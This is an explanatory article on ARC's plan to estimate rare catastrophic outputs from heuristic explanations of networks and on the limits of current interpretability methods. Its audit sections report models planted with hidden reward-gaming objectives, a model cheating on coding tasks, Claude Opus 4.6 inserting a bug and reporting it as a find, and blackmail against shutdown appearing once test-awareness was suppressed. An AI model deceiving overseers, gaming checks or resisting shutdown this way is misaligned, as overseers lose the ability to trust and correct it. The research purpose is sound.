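ARC's approach changed during 2025. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account from that December, describes the matching sampling principle as the framework for the past year's work. In 2026 Christiano, who had left ARC and since returned, replied to Matolcsi's criticisms. He said that capacity allocation no longer seemed necessary for explaining a network's computations, because ARC now intended to explain everything in a purely computational system. (Facts that a network learned from data still need separate treatment.)

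Christiano used chess as an example. ARC had once expected to accept some logical facts without an explanation, such as the rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. This was dangerous because the same reasoning might allow it to accept "the model tells the truth" as a basic fact. Christiano now thinks an estimator should be able to calculate how much a chess-playing network's chance of beating a particular opponent falls when it loses its queen. If the reduction were 96.2 per cent, the estimator should calculate it more accurately than someone could by having the networks play each other.

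ARC used to write the best guess of a quantity X, given a heuristic argument π, as G(X | π). Christiano now writes G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation the estimator may use. The guess should become more accurate as m increases. The argument π can be empty if X comes from a random network, but if the network has structure, π describes that structure and the estimator uses its computation on whatever π doesn't describe.

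In the example with 5,000 unexplained inputs, π would describe their outputs as arbitrary. The estimator could make only the general guess of 2 × 10⁻⁹ if m were small, but could check all 5,000 inputs if m were larger. Christiano accepts that the list of unimportant details like these is endless. The explanation no longer has to include them, because the estimator can examine them later if it has enough computation.

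ARC has already made this kind of trade-off by hand. For the 32-parameter network in *AlgZoo*, its researchers estimated the accuracy in two ways, using different approximate symmetries and different amounts of computation. For the 432-parameter network, ARC expects to have to combine feature analysis with this more exhaustive checking, mostly by algorithm.

Christiano hopes that a network with a trillion parameters will need a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters. A program would learn this explanation alongside the network during training, before anyone asked a particular question. ARC expects this size because of the no-coincidence principle. If an object had much more independent structure than its own size, ARC would regard that as an outrageous coincidence.

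A complete explanation can also be much shorter than the network but too slow to use. AlphaZero learned board games only by playing against itself, so in principle the rules of the games, the training program and the random numbers used in training describe its final weights completely. But anyone using this description would have to repeat the training to recover weights they already have. ARC suggests that useful advice might instead be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

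In ARC's formulation, the explanation has to cover both the network and the program that detects catastrophes. The function to explain can also include a second network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs. A mistake about the program or the second network could ruin the estimate in the same way as the missing invoice layout.

### How much of the critics' point remains

Christiano's explanation is supposed to answer typical questions about the network, but questions about catastrophes may not be typical. Suppose an estimator is accurate on average over a million questions. Its error on one of them could still be up to 1,000 times the typical error, because that would only roughly double the average squared error. Christiano allows for this by adding up to n bits of advice when someone picks out a question that takes n bits to specify. For one question in a million, that is about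 20 bits, although finding the right 20 bits could be difficult.

Doing as well as sampling is also too low a standard for very rare outputs, because guessing zero meets it. ARC's case therefore still depends on its hope that a complete explanation of a structured network will do much better than sampling.

Christiano has conceded much of the critics' point about completeness. He describes the new goal as an exhaustive account of a model's learned structure and acknowledges that this makes ARC's agenda look much more ambitious. In 2024, ARC could argue that its method needed less coverage than full reverse engineering because it would leave out unimportant mechanisms. ARC now aims to include every mechanism that training produced and to leave out only details with no structure, which a reverse engineer might also reasonably ignore.

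He has not conceded that a person must be able to read the explanation. An explanation with a trillion parameters would be useless to a person but could still be useful to an estimator. Dropping the readability requirement could make a complete account easier to obtain if reverse engineering is hard mainly because people can't follow what they find. If it is hard mainly because the structure is difficult to find, an algorithm would have the same difficulty, and ARC doesn't yet have an algorithm that can find it in trained networks in general.

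The new position is easier to test. Under the old plan, ARC could have dismissed an unexplained behaviour as not worth explaining. The 432-parameter network performs a purely computational task on random numbers, so Christiano's position implies that a mechanistic estimator should match sampling on it. If ARC keeps failing to build one, it can't attribute the failure to facts about the outside world.

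## How much must an explanation say about the world the network learned from?

A language model's behaviour depends on facts about the outside world, because it learned from text that people wrote. If someone types "Barack", the early language model GPT-2 will probably continue with "Obama". Matolcsi uses this example to show that explanations of a network have to stop somewhere. A historian could explain how Barack Obama became president, but GPT-2 doesn't contain that explanation. Its weights record only that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training text.

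This is an empirical regularity, a fact about the training data that a network has absorbed and that nothing inside the network explains further. Matolcsi thought ARC's project was most likely to fail on such facts. While working there, he noticed that his colleagues often put off the hardest questions until somebody had dealt with empirical regularities, on which they had made little progress.

### Where to stop explaining

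An explanation of GPT-2 has to take as given that "Obama" follows "Barack". But if an estimator may accept any pattern that holds in testing, it could also accept that the model behaves well when asked to, and a deceptive model would fit that pattern until its release. If the estimator must have a reason for every pattern it accepts, the explanation has to include the history behind the training text.

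Many facts fall between these extremes. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. By most ordinary standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. Matolcsi worried that a program rewarded for finding such connections would use its computation to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model never learned. This could take far more computation than training did.

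He also doubted that ARC could solve this by explaining only the model's reasoning and ignoring its knowledge of the world. The two may be hard to separate, and some of the knowledge matters. For example, if a model is waiting for a signal before it turns against its developers, the estimator needs to account for what the model expects to encounter after release.

### Three rare properties

Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. The developer can afford to examine 10,000 prompts, and each property appears in two of them. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three together is

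(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹².

In real text, the three properties probably aren't independent. Suppose one in ten extremely untrue prompts is also extremely unkind, and half the prompts with both properties are also extremely unnecessary. The probability is then 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 0.5, or 10⁻⁵, which is more than a million times higher than if they were independent. At a billion prompts a day, that is 10,000 catastrophes a day instead of about one every four months.

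The sample probably wouldn't reveal the correlation, because it contains only two untrue prompts and there is an 81 per cent chance that neither is unkind. Errors in the three separate rates matter much less than missing the correlation. Even if each property appeared in 7 prompts out of 10,000, about the highest rate that is plausible after two sightings, the product of the rates would rise only about 40-fold.

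In ARC's earlier example, an estimate that treated three conditions as independent would be wrong if a hidden computation drove all of them, but someone could in principle find that computation in the weights. Here the correlation comes from how people write. The weights determine how the model responds to such a prompt, but they may contain no information about how often people send one.

Matolcsi's test case of ten random dictionary words avoids this difficulty as long as ChatGPT can't search the web. The rule for choosing the words is exact, so the rule and the weights together determine the probability that ChatGPT's reply ends in a threat, however hard it is to calculate. If ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, the probability also depends on what is on the web.

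### Tools, people and other agents

The same problem arises whenever a model uses something outside itself. If a model solves problems by writing and running Python code, an explanation of its success has to include why the Python interpreter gives correct results. If the model consults people, the explanation has to include something about how people behave.

Christiano replied to Matolcsi in 2026 that ARC does want the explanation to include facts about the environment, such as that a calculator returns the right answer. ARC would learn these facts from data, by training flexible machine-learning models to predict what the environment does. The calculator's reliability would then be established by observation, and the network's weights would be used to derive what the network does with the results.

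Other agents are harder to explain. Matolcsi expects to find food in his local shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves, although he doesn't know where they buy it. He calls this a teleological explanation, one that relies on an agent's goal. He thinks we need such explanations to explain events concisely in a world full of agents, but they can hide what a safety test needs to find.

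In one of ARC's standard examples, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and its overseers watch through cameras. One explanation for why the cameras keep showing the diamond is that the AI is competent and has that as its goal. This explanation fits both an AI that protects the diamond and one that lets it disappear and fakes the picture. If the AI builds a second AI or hires people to do the work, an explanation based on their goals has the same weakness.

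Christiano agrees that a developer would be uncertain about the second AI, and says the first AI would be too. He says ARC's method doesn't guarantee that every future system will be aligned. ARC would offer its techniques to both human researchers and AI systems that do research, but the second AI would need its own analysis.

### "As well as the model does"

ARC's earlier answer to these examples was that an estimator needs to capture the relevant facts only as well as the model does. For example, it needs to account for untrue prompts tending to be unkind only if the model has learned this correlation, in which case the correlation is somewhere in the model's weights and the estimator should find it.

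Matolcsi found this reasonable for the three properties, but thought it would make the estimates much less useful for predicting ordinary accidents. A model usually has no information about how often people will provoke it into misbehaving. The standard suits deception better, because a model can't deliberately wait for a condition it can't recognise. But a model can recognise a condition perfectly without any information about how common it is, as Hilton's toy model could with documents from 2032. An estimator held to the same standard might find the dangerous branch and still get its probability badly wrong.

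The true frequency matters less if developers use the estimate only as a number to reduce during training. They can then choose input distributions on which the model seems likely to misbehave, without trying to match real use. Matolcsi considers this more promising, but he thinks it is very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample looks realistic. Describing one also requires knowledge of the world.

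Matolcsi never found a satisfactory definition of what a model "knows", either. He considered a deceptive model's own estimate of its trigger's probability, but that led back to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He also considered the probabilities that training has shaped because they help the model perform, as opposed to those that arise by accident. People at ARC sometimes called this "what SGD knows", after stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm. After writing this down, Matolcsi retracted it and said he was only repeating half-remembered words. He still couldn't explain what SGD would "know" about the probability of a threat after ten random words.

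ARC's 2026 account of its research describes a more concrete version, in which each fact the model learns in training also goes into the estimator's advice. Suppose the model learns that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. If the model planned to exploit this, the estimated probability of catastrophe should rise even if no human knew the chemistry. This approach depends on ARC's untested plan to record structure as training adds it, but such a record is at least easier to define than what the model knows.

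### Preferring simple facts

Christiano's 2026 answer to the dilemma is to take facts about the training data as given and derive the model's behaviour from them and the weights. The facts should be as simple as possible. He doesn't think this requires distinguishing what needs explaining from what doesn't.

The fact about "Obama" takes far fewer bits to state than the one about good behaviour. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so naming two of them takes about 31 bits. "This model always behaves nicely when asked" is a much longer statement because it refers to the model, and stating it as a fact about the data would mean describing all the weights. The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights, which at 16 bits each take about 24 billion bits.

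Christiano describes a data distribution that would make good behaviour a basic fact. Someone would have to draw prompts at random and discard every one on which this particular model misbehaves. Christiano considers this possible, but too complicated for any sensible learning method to adopt as a hypothesis.

An estimator could therefore assume that polite requests in the training text usually receive polite replies, but it would have to derive from the weights whether the model itself is polite. If the model is polite only when it detects a test, a correct derivation would have to include that detection.

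ARC hopes to produce a very long list of simple facts, corresponding roughly to a subset of the model's parameters, from which it can derive the model's performance. Falling apples and the orbiting Moon could be two separate entries on the list. The list might then be slightly longer than if a theory of gravity covered both, but nobody would have to discover a theory that the model lacks.

Someone still has to decide which facts to learn, so a form of capacity allocation is needed here too. Christiano proposes learning everything about the environment that is needed to predict the model's training loss, a measure of its errors. He argues that this would cover at least everything the model could have learned, since the model learned by reducing the same loss. The argument is good for facts that a deceptive model might use, but it helps less with the three properties, because a correlation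 that matters for one prompt in 100,000 may have almost no effect on the loss.

Sometimes there is no simpler fact, as with the memorised birthdays. Christiano expects dangerous models to differ from that case. He thinks misalignment requires internal mechanisms for planning, memory and inference, and that an estimator can derive what those mechanisms do.

### Learning about the data from samples

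ARC forbids its estimators to assume that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. It does allow them to learn about the world from samples, since nobody can calculate from first principles how many people will ask a chatbot for homework help. ARC treats the two differently because gradient descent has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature in this way. It makes an exception for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data.

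Other AI agents seem to be a larger exception. They are part of the environment for a model that reads their messages, but training has shaped them too, so ARC's reason for trusting samples doesn't apply. A reader asked whether the plan extends to many agents interacting over long periods, in a discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano's 2026 announcement that he was rejoining the organisation. The reader gave the example of the group of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

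When the samples are trustworthy, an estimator can do more with them than simple counting. In ARC's simplest example, each input is a single number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. The estimator uses the samples to estimate the mean, then calculates the model's average output over the fitted Gaussian.

Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the bad output occurs whenever the input exceeds 5. The true probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. With 10,000 samples, the estimated mean is typically within about 0.01 of the truth, so the estimated probability is off by about 5 per cent of its true value. Running the model on the same 10,000 samples would almost certainly produce no bad output.

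This accuracy comes from assuming that the inputs are Gaussian. If one input in a million came from another source and always exceeded 5, the true probability would be more than four times the estimate. The sample would have a 99 per cent chance of including no such input. For realistic text, ARC suggests replacing the Gaussian with a generative neural network. Matolcsi objects that the generator also has to learn from real data, so someone would still have to explain what it learned.

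ARC admits that it has spent very little time on these questions, although it now considers them well-defined technical problems. Christiano accepts in *Returning to ARC* and its discussion that, to succeed, ARC needs methods that work on models trained on real-world data. He also accepts that ARC will have to describe the world with learned hypotheses, which need to generalise well.

Hilton at first hoped that a formal theory of heuristic explanations for networks would be useful even without solving the problem of empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, he agreed that Matolcsi was "basically right" that no realistic alignment application could avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from empirical data. The one possible exception they found was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs. Hilton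 didn't find it compelling, partly because even that catastrophe might depend on learned facts, and partly because limiting the estimates to formally defined cases would make them less valuable.

He still thinks heuristic explanations are at least as hard a problem and easier to solve first, though he now favours some work on both problems at once. Christiano expects that if ARC fails, it will probably also fail on purely computational tasks. That would justify the order of work, but success on those tasks wouldn't show that the estimates are accurate for real prompts.

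### Can interpretability leave these facts out?

In an earlier post for ARC, Christiano argued that whatever blocks ARC's search for explanations would probably block interpretability too. But interpretability researchers can stop sooner when explaining a fact like "Obama" following "Barack". They can look for the part of the network that stores the association, check that changing it changes the output, and conclude that the network has memorised the fact, without knowing how often people type "Barack".

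They would need such frequencies to predict how often a failure will happen. A researcher who found features for the three properties, and the circuit connecting them to the catastrophe, would know what triggers the failure but not how common the trigger is. Multiplying the three rates would give the same unreliable estimate of 8 × 10⁻¹².

A readable explanation would help here, even if an algorithm doesn't need one to analyse the weights. Anyone who learned that the features stood for untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts would suspect from ordinary experience that they often occur together, and could look for examples in records of abusive messages. Matolcsi notes that the properties in ARC's explanations wouldn't have such convenient names. ARC's estimator would have to get the correlation from data.

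Interpretability also needs to account for the training data if the goal is to control what a future network learns. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that aligning models through their training data requires a deep understanding of how data shapes a network's structure and how that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs. It considers the objections that this understanding may be unnecessary or unattainable, but concludes that a shallow, empirical one is unlikely to be safe enough.

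*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that most existing techniques struggle with behaviour that involves large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. It recommends testing progress on narrower tasks, such as predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. A researcher can do this without knowing how often real users write that prompt, but a developer needs to know that to estimate the failure rate after release.

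## How much of a network can mechanistic interpretability explain today?

Interpretability researchers can trace how a large language model produces some of its answers, but they can't yet explain most of what it computes. Their methods reproduce the model imperfectly on ordinary text and can fail completely on unusual text. Even so, some audits have found hidden behaviour by examining a model's activations, although none described here produced a probability.

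### Finding features

A layer of a network can represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts by rebuilding each recorded activation vector x as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, and nearly all the strengths fᵢ are zero. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for computing the strengths, to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λS, where S is a penalty that grows as more features become active.

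A larger λ leaves fewer features to interpret but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers then name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

These names can be wrong even when the subject is simple. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100. They could check every feature against all 10,000 possible sums. One feature they had taken for "the answer ends in 5" was active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, not for other sums ending in 5, such as 7 + 8. They expect such mistakes to be worse for a subject like refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

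Features can also be narrower than the concepts people look for. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

### Tracing one answer

A list of features doesn't show how the model uses them. To find the connections between features, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It predicts the outputs of the model's MLP layers, using features that can each contribute to several later layers. The researchers can then replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and leave the attention layers as they are.

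To explain one answer, they run the original model on the prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed. They also add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong at each step, so that the final output matches exactly. The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the possible outputs and the errors. The strength of a connection from feature s to feature t is

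A = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t),

and the connections into a feature add up to its total input.

For example, when the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", Haiku completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that favour the word's first letter, then to features that favour "DAG".

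A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the nodes that contribute least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. They test the pruned graph by suppressing a feature in the original model and checking whether other features change as the graph predicts. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. The predictions are reasonably good one layer after the change, but the errors grow over later layers.

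There is no single figure for how much of the model this explains. On a small 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on each token, and its reconstruction error was 11.5 per cent. On Haiku it had 30 million features, with about 235 active, and the error was 21.7 per cent. These errors compound when the transcoder runs without corrections. In the 18-layer model, it then chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. (The researchers left out prompts on which the model was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so the figure for all text could be different.)

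Anthropic's researchers also estimated, more subjectively, that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph describes only part of the network's computation on a prompt.

Some failures come from holding attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Anthropic's researchers have since extended the method to explain where attention comes from, which fills some of these gaps.

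### DeepMind changes course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in 2025, as Lewis Smith and colleagues announced in the post *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe, which is a single direction in activation space fitted to labelled examples, did better than detectors built from sparse-autoencoder features. The gap mattered most on kinds of prompt missing from the training examples, which a detector of rare behaviour has to handle.

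Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argued in a 2025 post that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. The methods make errors that are hard to measure, and failing to find a deceptive mechanism is weak evidence that there isn't one. He thought other methods were unlikely to be highly reliable either, and favoured using interpretability as one safeguard among several. He, Smith and Bilal Chughtai also pointed out that testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that there are too few of these.

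The team's later post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, turned this into a general policy of starting from a concrete safety problem and using the simplest method that helps, whether or not it contributes to a complete account of the network.

### Building a network that people can read

Other researchers still want complete accounts, and some have tried training networks differently to get them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) say their ultimate goal is to fully understand a model's computations. They object that methods such as attribution graphs rely on abstractions that hide computations nobody fully understands, so the circuit they produce may partly reflect the choice of abstraction.

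Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other part of the network at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability.

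The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. This fully explains how the circuit does the task, but not everything its parts do. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them.

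In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for explanations that hold beyond one task. They set a single weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. They then used a language model to generate up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short Python function.

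The test of a rule has two parts. The first removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and measures how much of the lost performance comes back. The second keeps the weight only where the rule does not apply and takes the same measurement. If the first part recovers 80 per cent of the loss and the second 20 per cent, the rule scores min(0.8, 1 − 0.2) = 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The strictest version of the test requires a reliably high average over ten new samples of text.

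| Model | Nonzero weights that passed the strictest test |
|---|---:|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore helps a lot, but at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in each sparse model still lack a short explanation of this kind. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

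Sparse networks are also very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues doubt that these networks will ever match the most capable models, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In early experiments, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two at each layer, so that the sparse network could help explain the ordinary one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their test to leading models once someone finds a way to rewrite ordinary weights in more interpretable units.

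### The words a model could say

A newer method explains a small part of a large model's activity in ordinary words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same token t and at later tokens t′, and averages the answer over 1,000 prompts:

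J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Multiplying an activation vector by J_ℓ, and then by the weights that turn the final layer into words, gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the highest-scoring tokens included "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, although neither word appeared in the output.

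Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activity that a few of these word directions can describe, usually no more than 25 at a time. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, but some behaviour depends heavily on it. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its internal representation of that item with that of another. Replacing only the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time. Replacing only the rest, which makes up about 93 per cent of a typical concept's representation, did so 5 per cent of the time.

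The share of activity a method reconstructs is a poor guide to the share of behaviour it explains. A transcoder with an error of 11.5 per cent could be missing something essential, while the J-lens leaves out nearly all of the activity and still captures much of what the model needs for multi-step reasoning. Strongly suppressing the J-space reduced accuracy on multi-step problems almost to zero but barely affected accuracy on simple classification and factual multiple-choice questions. According to Anthropic's summary, the model also still conversed normally without the J-space. The J-lens therefore explains little of the routine processing that makes up most of a model's work.

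### From typical inputs to rare ones

Most of these methods learn from ordinary text and are evaluated by averages over it, so they can miss rare mechanisms, as ARC observed of sparse autoencoders. For example, in the test of individual weights, if removing a weight raised the model's loss by 10 but only on one token in 10 million, the average loss would change by 10⁻⁶. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim can't distinguish smaller effects from noise.

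The methods can also fail on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with odd capitals and misspellings. Haiku refused, but almost all the attribution graph's nodes on the altered words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They also warn that a transcoder with no error on its training text could still compute something different from the original model on other inputs.

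*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a language model, or circuit, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the head of the model's output distribution, meaning the most likely next tokens. For a given prompt, an output with a probability of one in a billion is far outside the head, so a circuit could match the head closely and still get that probability wrong by a large factor.

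However, an explanation of a mechanism can apply to inputs that researchers didn't use to find the mechanism. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, two opening brackets in 10 tokens would give an average of 0.2, and the model would correctly close a nested list. With the same two brackets in 40 tokens, the average would fall to 0.05, and the model would close the list as if it were not nested.

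Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this error, then confirmed it in the full network. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers had used an explanation fitted to typical inputs to find a failure on unusual ones. Someone who knew the exact distribution of list lengths could also estimate how often the model would fail, even if lists long enough to cause the error were too rare to sample. The researchers didn't attempt this, and the circuit is much simpler than anything that would produce a harmful plan.

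An attribution graph shows only the features that are active on its prompt, so a graph of an ordinary prompt would miss a mechanism that stays inactive on ordinary inputs, such as the branch in Hilton's model that activates only in 2032. To find such a mechanism, researchers would have to examine connections between features that don't depend on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues can compute weights for these connections, which might in principle link "the year is 2032" to bad behaviour. The approach worked well for addition, after the researchers kept only the features active on addition problems. Across the whole model, they found most connections hard to understand, partly because many are interference between features that rarely occur together. Discarding pairs of features that never occur together in a sample of inputs would remove some of that interference, but it could also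 remove the connection to a trigger that never appeared in the sample.

### Audits of hidden behaviour

Researchers can test interpretability by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether an audit finds it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit a set of supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without being told what was wrong, and three identified the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, but also searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the behaviour, so the result doesn't isolate how much interpretability contributed.

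Gurnee and colleagues later applied the J-lens to the same model and looked for the words "reward" and "bias" among the 25 highest-scoring tokens at the start of each response. Both words appeared consistently, even on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", and neither appeared on any prompt in a version of the model without the planted objective. This suggests that a hidden objective can leave traces on ordinary inputs, so an auditor might find it without finding its trigger.

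Another J-lens experiment examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" scored highly as the model began its replies, while a comparison model showed almost none of them. The J-lens showed no sign of the problem on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tested only conversation would have missed it.

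Both tests were easier than a real audit because the researchers knew what they had planted and chose the words to look for. Neither behaviour was rare. The first model added chocolate to ordinary recipes, and the second cheated on a large fraction of its tasks. A model that misbehaves on one input in a billion might show no such traces on the other inputs.

Gurnee and colleagues also found signs of misconduct that nobody had planted. In a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" as it began to describe the change, before the model had written any word suggesting deception. The researchers selected this single example, so it can't be used to estimate a detection rate.

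The researchers came closest to measuring a hidden tendency in a test where Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, 30 on each of six versions of the prompt. It often wrote that the situation was a test, and the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. After the researchers removed the directions for such words from its activations, the model called the situation a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 per cent.

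The 7 per cent rate was measured in the altered model, on six invented prompts. The original model showed no bad behaviour in 180 runs on those prompts, which gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1.7 per cent on its rate. That bound may not apply to real use, because the model's good behaviour depended partly on detecting that it was being tested.

In principle, the altered model could serve as the proposal for importance sampling, like the less safe models that Angell and colleagues used. But the importance weights of long replies would vary by orders of magnitude. A 1,000-token reply would have a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁵ if each token were 1 per cent less likely under the original model than under the altered one, and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ if each were 2 per cent less likely. A usable estimate would probably take far more than 13 examples, and it would still cover only the six prompts.

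## Can an explanation found by a machine be trusted if nobody can inspect it?

Mathematicians already accept some proofs that are too long for anyone to read. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and used a computer to check them. Some mathematicians were uneasy about relying on that program. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version in which Coq, a general-purpose proof checker, verifies every step. A sceptic now has to trust only the small core of Coq and confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, regardless of who or what found the proof.

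A program could also check every step of a heuristic explanation, but this wouldn't guarantee that the estimate is correct. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a small circuit with three inputs. If we treat its gates as independent, we estimate that the circuit outputs 1 with probability 30/64, or about 47 per cent. The true figure is 25 per cent, because two of the gates share an input. The first calculation follows the rules correctly, but accounting for the shared input still overturns it, whereas no later argument could overturn a valid proof.

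Confidence in a heuristic estimate therefore has to come from how someone searched for the explanation and from tests of the estimate itself.

### True but one-sided arguments

An explanation can mislead without containing anything false. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of estimating the sum of 20 digits, the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. Without any calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. Working out all 20 digits gives the true sum, 78.

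Suppose someone works out all the digits but shows the estimator only some of them.

| Digits shown | Estimate of the sum |
|---|---:|
| None | 90 |
| The nine that are 5 or more | 109.5 |
| The eleven that are 4 or less | 58.5 |
| All twenty | 78 |

Every digit shown is correct, but either selection makes the estimate worse than the original guess. Someone who knew the selection rule could do much better. If the nine shown are all the digits above 4, the other eleven must lie between 0 and 4 and should average about 2, which gives an estimate of 82. The estimator can't make this correction from the arguments alone, because the correction depends on who chose them and why.

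Selective omission can cause larger errors in larger problems. The sum of a million terms, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, is typically about 1,000 away from zero, but counting only the positive terms would give an estimate of about 500,000. For a rare output, suppose the default estimate is 10⁻⁹ and the network contains six relevant dependences. Three each make the output ten times likelier, and three each make it ten times rarer. Their effects cancel, so the default is right, but an explanation that includes only the three that make the output rarer would give 10⁻¹².

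Letting two opponents argue doesn't reliably fix this. In a finite version of an example from the 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues, 100 hidden numbers equal 2 and 200 equal −1, so their sum is zero. The estimator counts each hidden number as zero until a debater reveals it. One debater wants a high estimate and the other a low one, and they take turns revealing a number. After 100 turns each, the estimate is 100, because revealing a 2 moves the estimate twice as far as revealing a −1.

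A proven limit on the answer doesn't always help either. The same paper describes a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but someone who selects which arguments to present can swing the estimate between nearly −1 and nearly 1 indefinitely. The researchers think this happens only with badly behaved quantities, but they haven't proved it. They say that if it happened with quantities in general, it would "call into question the entire project" of formalising heuristic arguments.

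A search can make an estimate worse by chance, even if it isn't designed to mislead. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimator first estimates their sum as zero. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the first estimate was closer.

### An estimator that can't predict its own errors

The 2024 paper looks for formal conditions that would rule out unreasonable estimators. Its starting point is that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict the direction of its own mistakes, because it could then correct them in advance. The first proposed condition, iterated estimation, is

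G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

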